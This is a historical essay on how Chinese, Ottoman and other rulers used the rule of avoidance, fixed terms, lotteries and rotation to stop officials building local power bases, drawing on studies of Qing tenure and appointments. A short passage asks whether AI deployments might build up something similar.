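# Rotation of officials and the Chinese rule of avoidance: how rulers prevented local power bases, and whether AI agents build anything similar

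## Why do rulers move officials before they settle?

Rotation of officials means moving the people who govern on a ruler's behalf out of their posts on a fairly regular schedule. The rule of avoidance is a Chinese ban on officials serving in their native area, or alongside relatives and certain other close connections. Rulers adopted such measures largely because they feared local power bases, which are the followers, income, armed men or private knowledge that an official controls in his district and could use against the ruler.

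Three large states relied on moving officials for long periods. Chinese emperors barred officials from serving in their home provinces under several dynasties, ending with the Qing (1644–1911). Ottoman sultans (c. 1300–1922) rotated cavalrymen, governors and judges, most firmly in the sixteenth century and much of the seventeenth. The Soviet party leadership (1922–1991) moved regional party secretaries on no fixed schedule, partly to break up "family circles", the Soviet term for local officials who protected one another against Moscow.

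### Governing through other people

A ruler who cannot be in a province has to send somebody. Under the Qing, the most senior such official was the governor-general, who usually governed two provinces and held military, judicial and financial powers in them. *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty* (Chu and Saywell, 1984) points out that the Manchus, a small group of foreign conquerors, depended on this office to hold China. The county magistrate was at the bottom of the hierarchy. By the end of the dynasty, according to Columbia University's teaching material on the Qing state, one magistrate might govern up to 300,000 people, so he too had to work through others.

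Economists study arrangements of this kind as the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to someone who has his own interests and knows things the principal does not. For a human official, "delegate" is a safer word than "agent", which now also means a kind of AI system. Suppose a province sends the ruler less tax money than it did last year. The harvest may have failed, or the governor may have kept the difference. The governor knows which, but the ruler has only the money and the governor's own report. Punishing every shortfall would mean punishing honest governors in bad years, but forgiving them all would invite theft.

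The German sociologist Max Weber writes in *The Religion of China* that local administrations in imperial China deducted their own expenses from the taxes they collected and falsified the land registers. The central government did not know the gross income of its provinces, and the provincial governors did not know the income of the prefects under them.

Any employer may end up with a dishonest manager, but a governor is more dangerous because he may also command troops and courts, and because his position grows stronger the longer he stays. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026), a study of how autocrats handle their subordinates, cites research finding that company managers perform better as they learn a job but also grow more powerful the longer they hold it. It also cites a similar finding that ministers in democracies who stay long in one department learn to use its resources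 for their own goals, and that their civil servants win them over to the department's interests against those of the cabinet.

A governor makes friends in his province during the same years in which he learns to run it. The ruler cannot have the competence without the friendships, so he can only decide how much of both to allow. If he fears those friendships enough, he will move a governor who does his job well.

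*In Different Times* (Barkey, 1996), a study of Ottoman rule between 1550 and 1650, describes the same problem from the sultan's side. The Ottoman state needed elites to control society, but those elites might become more powerful than the state. The sultans avoided what Barkey describes in feudal Europe, where nobles inherited their land and often led their own peasants in revolt against the crown. An Ottoman peasant saw many landholders come and go in a lifetime and had little reason to follow any of them.

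### What a local power base consists of

A local power base has four components: followers, private knowledge, resources, and a say in who comes next.

An official's followers are people who owe him something, such as a job, a lenient verdict or a low tax assessment. Historians call the relationship a patron-client tie when he gives them protection and favours over a long time and they give him loyalty in return. An official posted to his home district already has some followers there, such as cousins and former schoolmates.

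Private knowledge is what the official knows about the district and the ruler does not, such as the real yield of the land or which families have hidden fields from the tax collector. It makes him hard to catch if he cheats, and it makes him hard to replace because his successor would have to learn it all from scratch.

Resources are the money, land, grain and armed men the official controls, and he can use them to bargain. Canboladoglu Ali Pasha, an Ottoman bandit chief of the early seventeenth century, promised the sultan's government more than 16,000 men for its eastern wars. Barkey reports that he demanded fourteen high administrative posts for himself and his associates in return.

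An official may have a say in both who succeeds him and who is appointed beneath him. If he can pass his post to a son or a client, he keeps much of his power base after he leaves. Weber notes that Chinese provincial governors nominated most of the district officials whom the court then appointed. Some Ottoman landholders paid bribes so that their sons would receive title to their land. Under Suleyman I (1520–66), the Ottoman government took away its higher provincial officials' power to grant land. Barkey interprets this as weakening their patronage, though she acknowledges that the historian Howard doubts whether the change amounted to centralization.

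Each component of a local power base helps to build the others. Money attracts followers, for example, and followers bring information. An official can take his money and his retinue with him when he moves. Weber described the Chinese mandarin arriving in his new province with many relatives, friends and personal clients, and the richest Ottoman officeholders also gathered retinues despite rotation. But land and a local clerk's memory of precedent stay behind, so moving an official breaks only the ties that depend on his being in the district.

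### Four devices

Rulers have used four main devices to keep officials from settling. The devices overlap in practice, and each affects more than one component but is aimed mainly at one.

| Device | What the ruler does | Component it is chiefly aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on home service | Refuses to post an official to his native area | Followers he would have on arrival |
| Fixed term | Sets in advance the date on which a posting ends | A say in who comes next |
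| Rotation | Moves officials out of their posts on a more or less regular schedule | Followers gained in the post |
| Discretionary reshuffle | Moves a chosen official to another post, at a time of the ruler's choosing | Resources and private knowledge |

The ban on serving at home takes effect before an official arrives, and the ruler can apply it without judging his character. But it doesn't stop him from making friends at his post later. The ban also had a purpose besides security. Columbia University describes Qing officials as having both a local and an imperial identity, and explains the rule of avoidance as a way to stop them from using their office to benefit their home province unfairly, which even a perfectly loyal official might do.

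Fixed terms and rotation are easy to confuse because the Qing combined them. An official usually served three years in one post and then moved to another. A fixed term only sets an end date, and the ruler may reappoint the same man to the same place. But the ruler regains control of the post on a known date, so no family can treat it as an inheritance. Rotation also moves the official out of the post, usually to another district.

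Tenure, the time an official actually spends in a post, also differs from the term the rules allow. Ottoman sultans benefited from this difference because officials knew that good behaviour might extend their stay. In Barkey's view, the uncertainty did as much as the schedule to keep them obedient.

At the height of the Ottoman Empire, the state owned about 87 percent of the land, and a cavalryman held the revenue of his villages only as long as the sultan let him. Barkey argues that brief tenure was possible only because of this arrangement. Where old families were strong enough to keep hereditary estates, the sultans had to make exceptions. Ottoman landholders differed from European nobles in what they owned as well as in how often they moved, so the comparison cannot show how much of the quiet in the provinces came from rotation alone.

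A reshuffle has no schedule, so a ruler can use it to target a single official. In 2024 Vladimir Putin moved Sergey Shoygu from Russian defence minister to secretary of the Security Council. Shoygu stayed in the leadership but no longer ran the ministry. Mobutu, the ruler of Zaire, moved provincial officials faster. He appointed eight regional commissioners in January 1967, replaced five of them in August, and moved commissioners at least once a year after that.

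Baturo and Olar distinguish reshuffling officials from dismissing them, which removes them from the ruling group. A dismissed official has little left to lose, and one who expects dismissal may move against the ruler first. In July 2023 the president of Niger decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who launched a coup two days later and ousted him. An official who changes posts loses his departmental connections and much of his job-specific knowledge, but he still has a reason to want the regime to last.

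Baturo and Olar counted dismissals and reshuffles in the cabinets of 206 autocratic regimes between 1967 and 2020. In a typical year, a ruler dismissed about one in seven top officials and reshuffled about as many. Rulers who relied on reshuffles stayed in office longer, while those who relied on dismissals lost power sooner. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for failed coups, the leader's strength and several other explanations, though they acknowledge that such data cannot prove a cause.

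The result supports the theory of the local power base less strongly than it seems to. The researchers had no data on individual officials' patronage and resources, so they could not test whether reshuffles work by breaking up power bases or by reassuring people about their jobs. Cabinet ministers are also an imperfect stand-in for governors, since they usually work in the capital, where the ruler can watch them.

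### Fear of officials was one motive among several

Weber treated moving officials as a normal technique of what he called patrimonial rule. The encyclopedia entry *patrimonialism* defines this as government by a royal household through slaves, mercenaries, conscripts or some other group without a power base of its own. Barkey cites Weber's *Economy and Society* for the observation that both Frankish courts and Islamic empires rotated their elites.

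In *The Religion of China*, Max Weber lists three-year terms followed by a transfer, bans on serving in one's home province and on employing relatives in the same jurisdiction, and censors who spied on other officials. He thought the transfers and the home-province ban kept officials from becoming independent lords and helped hold the empire together. But he gave at least as much credit to the examinations, which awarded office by education instead of birth. If he was right, the obedience of Chinese officials is poor evidence that transfers alone were effective.

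Weber also described the drawbacks. The new official often did not understand the local dialect, and he did not know the provincial law, which rested on precedent. He depended on a native adviser, whom he treated with deference and called his teacher, and on assistants from the province whom he paid out of his own pocket. Weber concluded that real power passed to these unofficial subordinates, and that the higher an official's rank, the less he could control them. Private knowledge was still out of the ruler's reach, because it now belonged to people he had not appointed and did not transfer.

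Qing emperors had ways to find out what officials kept to themselves without moving anyone. They gave governors and governors-general overlapping duties so that each would check the other, as Chu and Saywell describe. They also let provincial officials send secret reports straight to the throne in locked containers, bypassing the court staff. An emperor who heard about a province from several rivals depended less on any one of them. But a second informant did not weaken a governor's control over his followers or troops, so emperors still moved officials as well.

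Some rotation had little to do with distrust at first. The Ottoman state had too many candidates for too few posts, so it moved men in and out of office to give each a turn. Temporary appointments also meant that it didn't have to pay every official all the time when the treasury was empty. Barkey argues that the sultans' administrators used rotation to manage these crises, discovered that it also gave them more control, and kept it because it suited them. She also finds that Mehmed II (1451–81) and Selim I (1512–20) deliberately imposed rotation on landed families who resisted it.

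The two explanations are compatible, since a practice can begin as a way of sharing out jobs and survive because it weakens rivals. Because either one could produce a rotation schedule, the schedule alone does not prove that a ruler feared his officials. Even with separate evidence of that fear, we would still need to show that rotation worked.

Delegates today include software. A model is a trained AI system, defined by its weights, the numbers set during training. Whoever holds the weights can run many identical copies at once. An AI agent is a running copy that has tools and a task and acts over many steps. A deployment is a model at work in a particular post, together with its instructions, stored memory, permissions and connections to other systems. The organisation running a deployment can replace its model, much as a ruler can recall a governor. For a deployment, the four components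 would be people who depend on it, knowledge that nobody else has, resources under its control and influence over what succeeds it. The open question is whether deployments build up anything like these, and whether replacing the model would remove what had built up.

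## How did China keep officials out of their home provinces?

Under the rule of avoidance, officials served in places where they had no followers. In *Designing Heaven's Will*, a study of how imperial China filled junior government posts, Bó and Chen (2021) date the rule to the second century, well before examinations became the normal way into office.

Bó and Chen acknowledge that the rule deprived the court of officials who knew their regions as natives. The court accepted this because it feared that local elites would take over the office, especially in remote regions.

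### The rule before the Qing

To keep officials from doing each other favours, the Later Han court (25–220) forbade families joined by marriage to supervise one another and stopped men from two provinces from governing each other's province. It then tightened these bans into a law called the "three mutual avoidances". In the 170s Cai Yong, a scholar at court, complained that the law had made eligible men so hard to find that two northern provinces had long gone without chief officials. Each new ban left fewer men who could fill a post, and Qing administrators were still struggling with this problem in the nineteenth century.

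Before the Sui dynasty (581–618), local governors chose much of their staff from families in the district. The Sui court took over those appointments and barred men from holding office in their home areas. This prevented governors from rewarding the leading families with posts and stopped those families from surrounding a new governor with their own sons.

A ban on home service works best against men whose power comes from their home district, and not every Chinese elite drew its power that way. The great families of the Tang dynasty (618–907) clustered in the capital cities and married one another. The Tang court tried to stop the most prominent of them from intermarrying, but the marriage ban only raised their standing. *Networks rewired* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a study of native-place ties among officials, cites research finding that these families no longer had direct links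 with their ancestral homes. Keeping their members out of their ancestral provinces would therefore have done little to weaken them.

The Song dynasty (960–1279) had the first assignment procedure that historians can reconstruct in detail. Four times a year, officials announced the vacancies and called the candidates one by one, in order of degree and examination results. Each candidate named the post he wanted, and the officials approved or refused the request. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) ended this choice, and its Ministry of Personnel assigned each man a post outside his native province.

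The Ming court applied the rule unevenly. According to Zheng and colleagues, it let some officials from provinces with few successful examination candidates govern their home areas. It also kept men from the most successful provinces out of important tax posts, wherever those posts were. The court seems to have feared officials from a province more when many of them served in government.

### What the Qing rule covered

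Under the Qing, an official could not serve in his native province or, according to Columbia University, in an adjacent one. The ban across the border covered only posts within 500 li (nearly 300 kilometres) of his home. A man from eastern Hunan could not govern a county just over the border in Jiangxi, but he could govern one on the far side of Jiangxi. Without the distance rule, he might have governed people who spoke his dialect and had married into his family.

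Officials who ran the government schools only had to stay out of their home prefecture, the unit between the county and the province. They did not collect taxes or judge cases, so they had less to offer their friends.

Two other bans covered personal ties. An official could not take a post where a relative was already serving, or where his teacher or student was. An examiner counted as the teacher of every man he passed, so that ban also covered ties made through the examinations. Bó and Chen consider the ban on home service the most important of the three for junior posts. Most men's relatives lived in their home region, so keeping a man out of that region usually kept him away from his relatives too.

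The ministry could check a man's native place against his examination records. Candidates had to report it when they sat the examinations, often many years before they sought a post. The surviving records of Ming graduates usually give each man's home county or prefecture, and they also name his father, grandfather and great-grandfather.

### How a new magistrate reached his county

Suppose a man from Hunan earned the *jinshi*, the highest examination degree, in about 1800. Few candidates got that far. *Merit-based Recruitment and Government Performance* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) cites estimates that about 1.5 percent of candidates passed the local examinations, 6 percent of those who went on passed the provincial one, and 18 percent passed the national one.

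The graduate then went home to wait for the ministry to call him. Will (2011) notes in *Expectant Officials in Provincial Capitals in the Nineteenth Century* that this might take ten to twenty years for those outside the top ranks. Bó and Chen cite an average of about eight years for *jinshi* who became county magistrates between 1796 and 1820. A graduate might also work as an intern, "watching government" for anywhere from a few days to three years, depending on the reign.

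Eventually the ministry put him on its list for the month. Liu and Zhang describe three steps:

1. The ministry counted the new vacancies.
2. It drew up a list of the same number of waiting officials, taking them from each category of qualification in a fixed order.
3. It matched the officials on the list to the vacant counties by lottery.

Everyone on the list went into the same draw, including those who had not passed the higher examinations. Some of these had bought their qualification, some had the recommendation of a senior official, and others were the sons of senior officials.

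The draw took place in public, watched by the Censorate, the body that investigated other officials. Staff sealed the names of the candidates and the posts beforehand. A supervisor then drew a candidate from one tube and a post from another. If he drew a Hunan county for a candidate from Hunan, he applied the rule of avoidance by setting that county aside and drawing again until he found one outside the province. He announced the match immediately and returned the Hunan county to the tube for someone else.

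The new magistrate still had to appear before the emperor, who could change the assignment if the man seemed unsuited to a difficult county. The magistrate then left to serve a three-year term in a place where he probably knew nobody.

Liu and Zhang count 1,440 counties, of which the ministry filled 1,066 ordinary ones by lot. Provincial governors had more discretion over the others, which included the most important counties. Will gives the example of Shanghai. In 1610, under the Ming, a new graduate called Xu Rijiu became its magistrate after two months of observing government work, and he had a hard time there. The Qing would never have sent a beginner to Shanghai. Under their system, the provincial governor moved an experienced official there and asked the ministry for approval afterwards.

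This made sense if the aim was competent government, but it weakened the protection against local power bases, because the governor chose who ran the most important counties and those officials owed their posts to him.

### Why the ministry drew lots

The rule of avoidance barred an official from serving in his home province and some land around it, but he could still be sent to any of hundreds of other counties. Before 1594, officials at the Ministry of Personnel chose the county for each candidate. A man with a friend in the ministry could hope for a rich county, and a powerful clan could try to get a sympathetic magistrate sent to its district. Many people came to believe that factions and clans were deciding appointments.

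In 1594 the minister of personnel, Sun Piyang, introduced a lottery for assigning posts. Clerks wrote the names of posts on sticks, and candidates drew the sticks from tubes. Ministry officials couldn't sell posts because they didn't control the draw, and new magistrates owed them no favours. As Bó and Chen explain, the lottery also let the emperor limit the clans' influence without making every decision himself. In 1628 the Chongzhen emperor chose grand secretaries, who were among the highest officials in the state, by lot and told his ministers that he was leaving the choice to Heaven.

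The lottery moved the opportunity for cheating to the tubes, and critics soon reported that someone had tampered with their contents. The Qing tried to stop this kind of fraud with sealed names and supervisors from the Censorate.

Even an honest lottery could not match a man's abilities to his post. In the Ming lottery, a top graduate might draw a middling post while a better post stayed vacant. The Qing reduced this problem by holding a separate draw for each type of post, with its own list of candidates. But this left fewer posts that each man could draw, so the rule of avoidance was more likely to leave a post empty.

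For example, two candidates might be left, one from Hunan and one from Sichuan, with posts remaining in Hunan and Guangdong. If the man from Sichuan goes first and draws Guangdong, the man from Hunan cannot take the Hunan post, so it stays vacant and he has to wait for a later session. If the man from Hunan goes first, he must take Guangdong, and the man from Sichuan can then take Hunan.

In 1824 the Qing changed the order accordingly, so that candidates who had to avoid one of the posts in the tube drew first. Bó and Chen prove that this could never leave more posts empty than the old procedure did, and would sometimes leave fewer. Posts could still go unfilled when several candidates had posts to avoid. For example, two men from Hunan and one from Guangdong might draw for one post each in Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. If the man from Guangdong drew first and got Sichuan, one of the men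 from Hunan would be left without a post. Bó and Chen show that splitting both the candidates and the posts between two tubes would fix this under a fairly mild condition, as long as avoidance is the only restriction.

The average wait for a *jinshi* to become a county magistrate fell from about eight years in 1796–1820 to 5.5 years in 1821–1850. This is consistent with the reform having worked, but nobody has direct figures for how many posts each draw left empty. The wait also depended on how many men were in the queue and how often magistrates left their posts.

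### What the lottery reveals about the magistrates

Economists usually find it hard to tell whether one kind of official governs better than another, because better-connected officials tend to get easier posts. The Qing lottery largely removes this problem. Liu and Zhang used it to compare magistrates who held one of the two higher examination degrees with those who entered office in other ways, such as purchase or recommendation.

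Liu and Zhang collected 7,546 appointments to 493 counties in eight provinces between 1736 and 1795, leaving out counties where the ministry did not use the lottery. About 70 percent of the magistrates were examination graduates. They then compared what happened in the same county under different magistrates.

When a disaster struck the region, counties under examination graduates were 1.54 percentage points more likely to provide relief. Because relief was rare in these records, this was an increase of 28 percent, from roughly 5.5 to 7 cases in a hundred. The graduates were also more likely to build schools and meet their tax targets, and fewer of their subordinates had records of misconduct. They finished criminal cases about 0.6 months, or 5 percent, sooner, and the Ministry of Justice did not overturn more of their decisions.

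Local people were also more likely to put the graduates on honorary lists in local histories. This is weaker evidence, because educated families usually compiled those histories and may have preferred magistrates educated like themselves.

The draw was not perfectly random. No county could receive a man from its own province, and the emperor could change an assignment after meeting the official. The provincial rule matters little when comparing magistrates of the same county, since each county excluded the same group of men throughout. Because the emperor could change assignments, Liu and Zhang checked whether graduates had ended up in different sorts of counties, and found no significant differences in population, tax quota, distance from Beijing or several other characteristics.

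The study also found that the graduates were less likely than the other magistrates to come from elite families and had fewer family ties to top officials. An open examination therefore seems to have brought in men with fewer patrons, and the lottery kept any patrons from choosing which county a man was sent to.

But Liu and Zhang's results do not show that the rule of avoidance itself improved government. Every magistrate in the study was an outsider in his county, so there were no native magistrates to compare them with. Researchers have had to look for that comparison in modern states.

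### Native-place ties moved to the capital

The rule of avoidance kept an official away from his home province while he was in office, but it did not end his ties there. Most of his extended family stayed in the province. He had to return for 27 months of mourning when a parent died, and again when he retired. While in office, he could also meet other men from his province in Beijing.

Officials from the same place began to set up native-place associations there in the early fifteenth century. A man from what is now Wuhu, in Anhui province, founded the first one by 1410. An association usually had its own building where members could meet. There were eventually about 400 associations, and Jiangxi province alone had 47.

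The historian Ho Ping-ti gave three reasons for the growth of these associations: the mourning custom, the rule of avoidance, and the duty to report one's native place at the examinations. The rule of avoidance may have made the associations more attractive, since officials who could not work at home had to look after their home's interests from a distance. Zheng and colleagues agree that all three played a part, but point out that avoidance had existed for centuries before native place became so important among officials. They attribute that shift to a change in the examinations.

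In 1397 the first Ming emperor found that every successful candidate in that year's national examination came from the south. He had the papers marked again and awarded degrees only to northerners. He also ordered a system of regional quotas, which the government began to enforce in 1427. Before then, three southern provinces had produced 47.2 percent of all *jinshi*, the graduates of this examination. Their share fell to 35.2 percent afterwards, and the northern provinces' share rose from 27.8 to 36.1 percent.

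The quotas gave every official a reason to count how many men his province had in the government. Copyists rewrote every paper in the national examination so that examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting, and numbers replaced the candidates' names. But to apply the quotas, the examiners had to know where each candidate came from, and they could misuse that information.

Zheng and colleagues looked for favouritism in the results of 12,752 men who earned the *jinshi* between 1400 and 1580. They found that a man ranked higher when he came from the same province as one of the chief examiners, after accounting for his age, earlier examination results, family and several other factors. High rank put a man on a faster track to important posts.

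The advantage was small. The researchers' model implies that if two graduates were alike in every other way, the one from an examiner's province would rank higher about 52 times in 100. The researchers also describe the advantage as equivalent to about nine years of effort for a typical graduate of 33, which makes it sound larger than it was. They used youth as a measure of talent, and youth had only a modest effect on rank. The advantage would hardly decide one man's career, but it could add up for a province that regularly supplied examiners.

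Other results fit the idea that examiners were looking after their home provinces. Nearly all the favouritism came from examiners from outside the three most successful provinces, who had fewer allies in the government. The favouritism was stronger among examiners with more brothers, whose families had more to gain from policies that favoured their home. It was also stronger when taxes took a smaller share of household income, which the researchers take as a sign that the state was less able to hold examiners to account.

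Candidates from an examiner's home county had no advantage when examiners could not see candidates' counties on the papers. In the final palace examination, where examiners could see everyone's details, these candidates did have an advantage, and it was larger than that of candidates who shared only the examiner's province.

The evidence that the quotas caused this favouritism is weaker than the evidence that it existed. Rankings survive for only two examinations before 1427, covering 212 men in the main analysis. The researchers found no favouritism in those years, but with so few men they could easily have missed it. Examiners may also have always wanted to help men from their own provinces, and the quotas may only have let them see who those men were. The palace examination offers a partial check, because its examiners had always known where candidates came from. Favouritism appeared there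 only after 1427 too, though the result is statistically weak.

Outside the examinations, native-place ties helped officials build political alliances. Zhang Juzheng (1525–1582), the most powerful minister of his time, came from Huguang, a province covering today's Hubei and Hunan. Of the 70 active members of the group that carried out his reforms, 11 came from Huguang and another 21 were outsiders who had once served there and received his patronage. The rule of avoidance barred Zhang from governing Huguang himself, but it also filled the province's offices with outsiders who had good reason to please its most powerful native.

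In the 1850s the Qing official Zeng Guofan was at home in Hunan, mourning his mother, when the court asked him to help fight the Taiping rebels. He raised an army there through local ties, which the rule of avoidance was supposed to prevent. By 1893 Hunan supplied 58 of the 350 highest officials in the empire, almost twice as many as any other province, even though its examination results were below average. Berkelbach van der Sprenkel (1996), in *The Chinese Civil Service*, attributes this to the influence of Zeng and his family, and sees it as part of a persistent pattern in which high officials promoted relatives and men from their own districts. Some of the Hunanese had probably earned their promotions in the war, so favouritism may not explain all 58. The rule of avoidance kept these men out of office in Hunan but didn't limit how many of them could hold office in other provinces or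 the capital.

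## What did short terms do to Chinese local government?

The rule of avoidance and the lottery determined where a Qing magistrate served. His term was three years, but most magistrates left before it ended.

### How long officials stayed

Chu and Saywell give tenure figures for five provincial offices. The financial commissioner ran a province's treasury, and an independent department was a district that answered directly to the province.

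| Office | Years covered | Tenures under one year | Tenures under three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial commissioner | 1796–1908 | 45.9% | 81.6% |
| Provincial judge | 1796–1908 | 40.1% | 89.6% |
| Prefect | 1644–1911 | 46.7% | 76.1% |
| Magistrate of an independent department | 1644–1911 | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| County magistrate | 1644–1911 | 49.0% | 78.8% |

About half of county magistrates left within a year, and only about one in five stayed for three years or more. A magistrate who left within a year saw at most one autumn harvest in his county, so if villagers told him the crop was unusually poor, he had no earlier year to compare it with.

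More than a third of the officials who left within a year did so because they were promoted. Others died, lost their posts or went home to mourn a parent.

Governors-general stayed in each post for an average of about two years and nine months. This figure is hard to compare with the magistrates' figures because a few very long tenures can raise an average substantially.

The court kept experienced governors-general and moved them around, which Chu and Saywell attribute partly to its fear of rival power bases. Of the 504 men who held the office, 201 held it more than once, and they all served an average of just over five years in total as governor-general. Only 8.9 percent ever returned to a post they had held before, and only 15 percent rose directly from governor to governor-general in the same province. Under the Qianlong emperor (1736–95), average total service rose to more than seven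 years, although single tenures were shorter than in most other periods.

The averages give little support to their further argument that the Manchu rulers moved Han Chinese officials faster because they trusted them less. If distrust had shortened Han officials' terms, Manchu officials should have stayed longer, but Han Chinese governors-general averaged about two years and nine months in each post, and Manchus about a month less. Chinese bannermen, whose families had joined the Manchus and served in their hereditary military units, averaged almost four years, but they held most of these posts in the first decades of the dynasty, when tenures were generally longer.

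Short tenures seem to have been normal throughout the personnel system. Rulers' fear of officials could explain this, but so could a steady flow of promotions and punishments. About a quarter of all governor-general tenures ended in demotion or dismissal.

The court made exceptions where experience mattered most. Some governors-general managed the Yellow River and the Grand Canal instead of a province. Nearly half of those appointed to these river posts more than once returned to the same post. Promotion from governor to governor-general in the same place was most common on the frontier. Chu and Saywell suggest that distance and the need for local experience made it sensible there.

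### New to the county, but not to government

Historians can now follow most late Qing officials through their whole careers. *Big Data for the Study of Qing Officialdom*, by Chen, Campbell and colleagues, describes a database built from quarterly rosters of officials. Each roster listed about 12,500 regular posts and the men who held them. By 2020 the database had more than 3.8 million records, with nearly complete coverage after 1830.

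Campbell and Gao (2023), in *Organizational Demography of the Qing Civil Service, 1830–1911*, used these records to study how long officials stayed in government, rather than how long they held each post. A man could serve for twenty years and hold ten posts. Many officials left in their first year, but those who stayed longer were much less likely to leave afterwards, so most officials had short careers even though those serving at any given moment were fairly experienced.

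These two findings can both be true, although they sound contradictory. Suppose ten men join the service every year, and five leave after one year while the other five stay for twenty. After twenty years, the service will contain five short-stayers and a hundred long-stayers. Long-stayers will then be half of all the men who ever joined, but about 95 percent of those at work on a given day.

A magistrate new to his county might therefore have governed several others, so short terms reduced officials' local knowledge more than their general skill. He would know how to run a trial or draw up a tax report, but not which family had been quarrelling with its neighbours over a ditch for thirty years.

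The Qing tried to put experienced officials where they were most useful. It rated each county on whether it lay on a busy route, had a heavy load of official business, was slow to pay its taxes, or had unruly people. Counties that met three or four of these criteria counted as important, and the governor usually chose their magistrates.

Koss's *Political Geography of Empire* finds that some of the ratings were biased or out of date and that officials manipulated others. But the ratings still affected how the state governed. The many routine counties tended to have smaller governments and more first-time magistrates than priority counties. A beginner in a routine county had to learn both his job and his district, probably in less than three years.

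### Too many men for the posts

An expectant official had qualified for office but was still waiting for a post. The queue was already long in 1800, and it probably grew later in the century. Campbell and Gao find that the rate at which officials left the service declined for much of the period after 1850, so fewer posts opened up. A growing number of men with purchased degrees were also competing for them.

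A government with more candidates than posts can shorten tenures to give more men a turn. With 1,440 counties, cutting the average tenure from three years to eighteen months raises the number of magistracies that open each year from 480 to 960. The Ottoman state rotated its officials partly for this reason.

Qing governors could appoint acting officials to most local posts on their own authority, and they did so much more often from the middle of the nineteenth century. An acting post that lasted a few months gave one expectant official some income and then became free for the next. In 1876 and 1877 the court limited these appointments to a tenth of the posts in counties and departments.

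It is therefore plausible that the queue shortened tenures, but the figures cannot prove it. Chu and Saywell's figures for magistrates combine data from the whole dynasty, so they do not show whether tenures fell as the queue grew. Campbell and Gao measured how long men stayed in the service, which could be a long time even if each posting was very short.

Under Korea's Yi dynasty (1392–1910), many counties kept lists of their magistrates, and Wagner, in *The County Magistrate in Yi Korea*, used five of these lists to calculate average tenure. In Kyongju, a city with the rank of secondary capital, it rose from 1.08 years for magistrates who served between 1392 and 1418 to 2.13 years in 1456–1506, then fell to 1.36 years in 1725–1800 and was still 1.36 in the nineteenth century.

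Not all the other counties showed the same pattern as Kyongju. In Unbong, average tenure fell from 2.5 years in the late sixteenth century to 1.49 in the eighteenth, but two other counties showed no clear trend. Wagner had expected tenures to become much shorter as the dynasty aged, but concluded that the evidence for this was weak.

The Korean lists suggest a cause that had little to do with magistrates' local power. Tenures shortened in four of the five counties in 1674–1724, when factions at court were fighting especially bitterly. Each time power changed hands, the winners would have had a reason to replace the losers' appointees. At the same time, men from Seoul were taking over the posts. None of the 110 magistrates who served in Kyongju between 1695 and 1849 is known to have lived in the surrounding province. Kyongju's magistrates were outsiders who served short terms, but this may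 not have been intended to break up local power bases.

### Checking on officials who soon left

Every three years the Qing government evaluated its provincial officials in the "great reckoning". Each official's immediate superior wrote a report, which passed through the governor and governor-general to the Ministry of Personnel. The best rating usually earned an official an audience with the emperor and a promotion. Superiors had reason to be careful, since they could lose their own posts over a subordinate's misconduct.

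The court took extra care in evaluating the financial commissioner and the provincial judge, who worked directly under the governor. The governor and governor-general evaluated them separately and sent their reports straight to Beijing. The court forbade the governor and governor-general to compare opinions so that they could not coordinate their reports.

Short tenures made these evaluations less useful. A magistrate who stayed for one year had about a one-in-three chance of being in his post for a three-yearly evaluation. His superiors were usually newcomers too. Chu and Saywell note that governors and governors-general had short tenures and little direct contact with anyone below a prefect, so they could add little to the reports on lower officials.

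In 1679 two of the most senior officials in Fujian needed a secretary to explain how they should supervise the other officials. The new governor did not know whether he or the governor-general was supposed to begin the evaluation, and neither did the financial commissioner he asked. The commissioner's secretary explained that the governor traditionally handled civil officials and the governor-general handled military ones. The commissioner checked the files and found that the secretary was right.

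Some evaluations were also dishonest. A 1666 edict acknowledged that governors and governors-general took bribes during evaluation years, with the price depending on the payer's rank. A 1681 edict complained that governors and governors-general gave colleagues undeserved ratings as favours, expecting favours in return.

The court's other safeguard was to give a governor-general and the governors of his provinces overlapping powers. Both could recommend officials, command troops and write directly to the emperor, and each could accuse the other of wrongdoing.

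In 1710 this arrangement worked as the court intended. Zhang Boxing, the governor of Jiangsu, wanted to report a famine in the north of his province. Gali, the governor-general, tried to stop him, probably because Gali had failed to report the flood that caused the famine. Zhang wrote to the emperor anyway, and the court responded favourably to his request for relief.

But governors and governors-general rarely accused each other. In 1670 the Kangxi emperor ordered that any of them who failed to report a colleague's misconduct be demoted three ranks. The order seems to have changed little. Qing officials worked under so many rules that almost anyone could be guilty of something, so a man who accused his colleague could expect an accusation in return.

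The overlap also caused confusion. At the start of his reign, the Qianlong emperor complained that subordinates did not know whose orders to obey and that decisions were not being made. He kept both offices anyway, because he wanted them to watch each other.

Short terms may have made collusion harder, since two officials who had just met had less time to arrange it. But short terms also meant that neither knew the province well enough to catch the other's lies.

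### Who knew the county?

When a magistrate left, most of the staff of his office, or yamen, stayed. The clerks kept the tax registers and drafted documents, while the runners delivered summonses, made arrests and helped collect taxes. A clerk who worked for twenty years in a county where magistrates stayed for eighteen months would have served about thirteen magistrates.

Some minor officials stayed too. One was the yin-yang officer, a government diviner who chose lucky days for ceremonies and building work and supervised the local fortune-tellers. *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (Brown 2025) shows that such posts lasted until the end of the empire. The rule of avoidance did not apply to these diviners or to other low-ranking local officers, so they knew the dialect, the customs and the important families. Together they outnumbered the magistrates, and many stayed in office longer.

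Nanbu County in Sichuan had twelve officials, including a yin-yang officer, who supervised diviners. Across the empire, diviners, doctors and the heads of Buddhist and Daoist associations held between a quarter and a third of the official positions in county and prefectural government. Yin-yang and medical officers had no government salary, and a yin-yang officer lived mainly on fees from the public and from the diviners he supervised. Brown cites a 1903 complaint that officers in one part of Sichuan were charging diviners more than ten times the legal amount.

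The magistrate began the appointment of a yin-yang officer by sending a candidate's name to the provincial government. A newly arrived magistrate could hardly have known the local diviners, so he probably relied on people who did. The local gentry, the educated families from whom many officials came, had an interest in the choice because a yin-yang officer could speak up for them inside the government.

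The gentry also influenced taxation. A surcharge on the land tax paid for part of the cost of government, and until the mid-nineteenth century the magistrate's office set the surcharge rate in consultation with leading gentry. The magistrate needed their cooperation to collect the tax, and they could expect a different magistrate soon.

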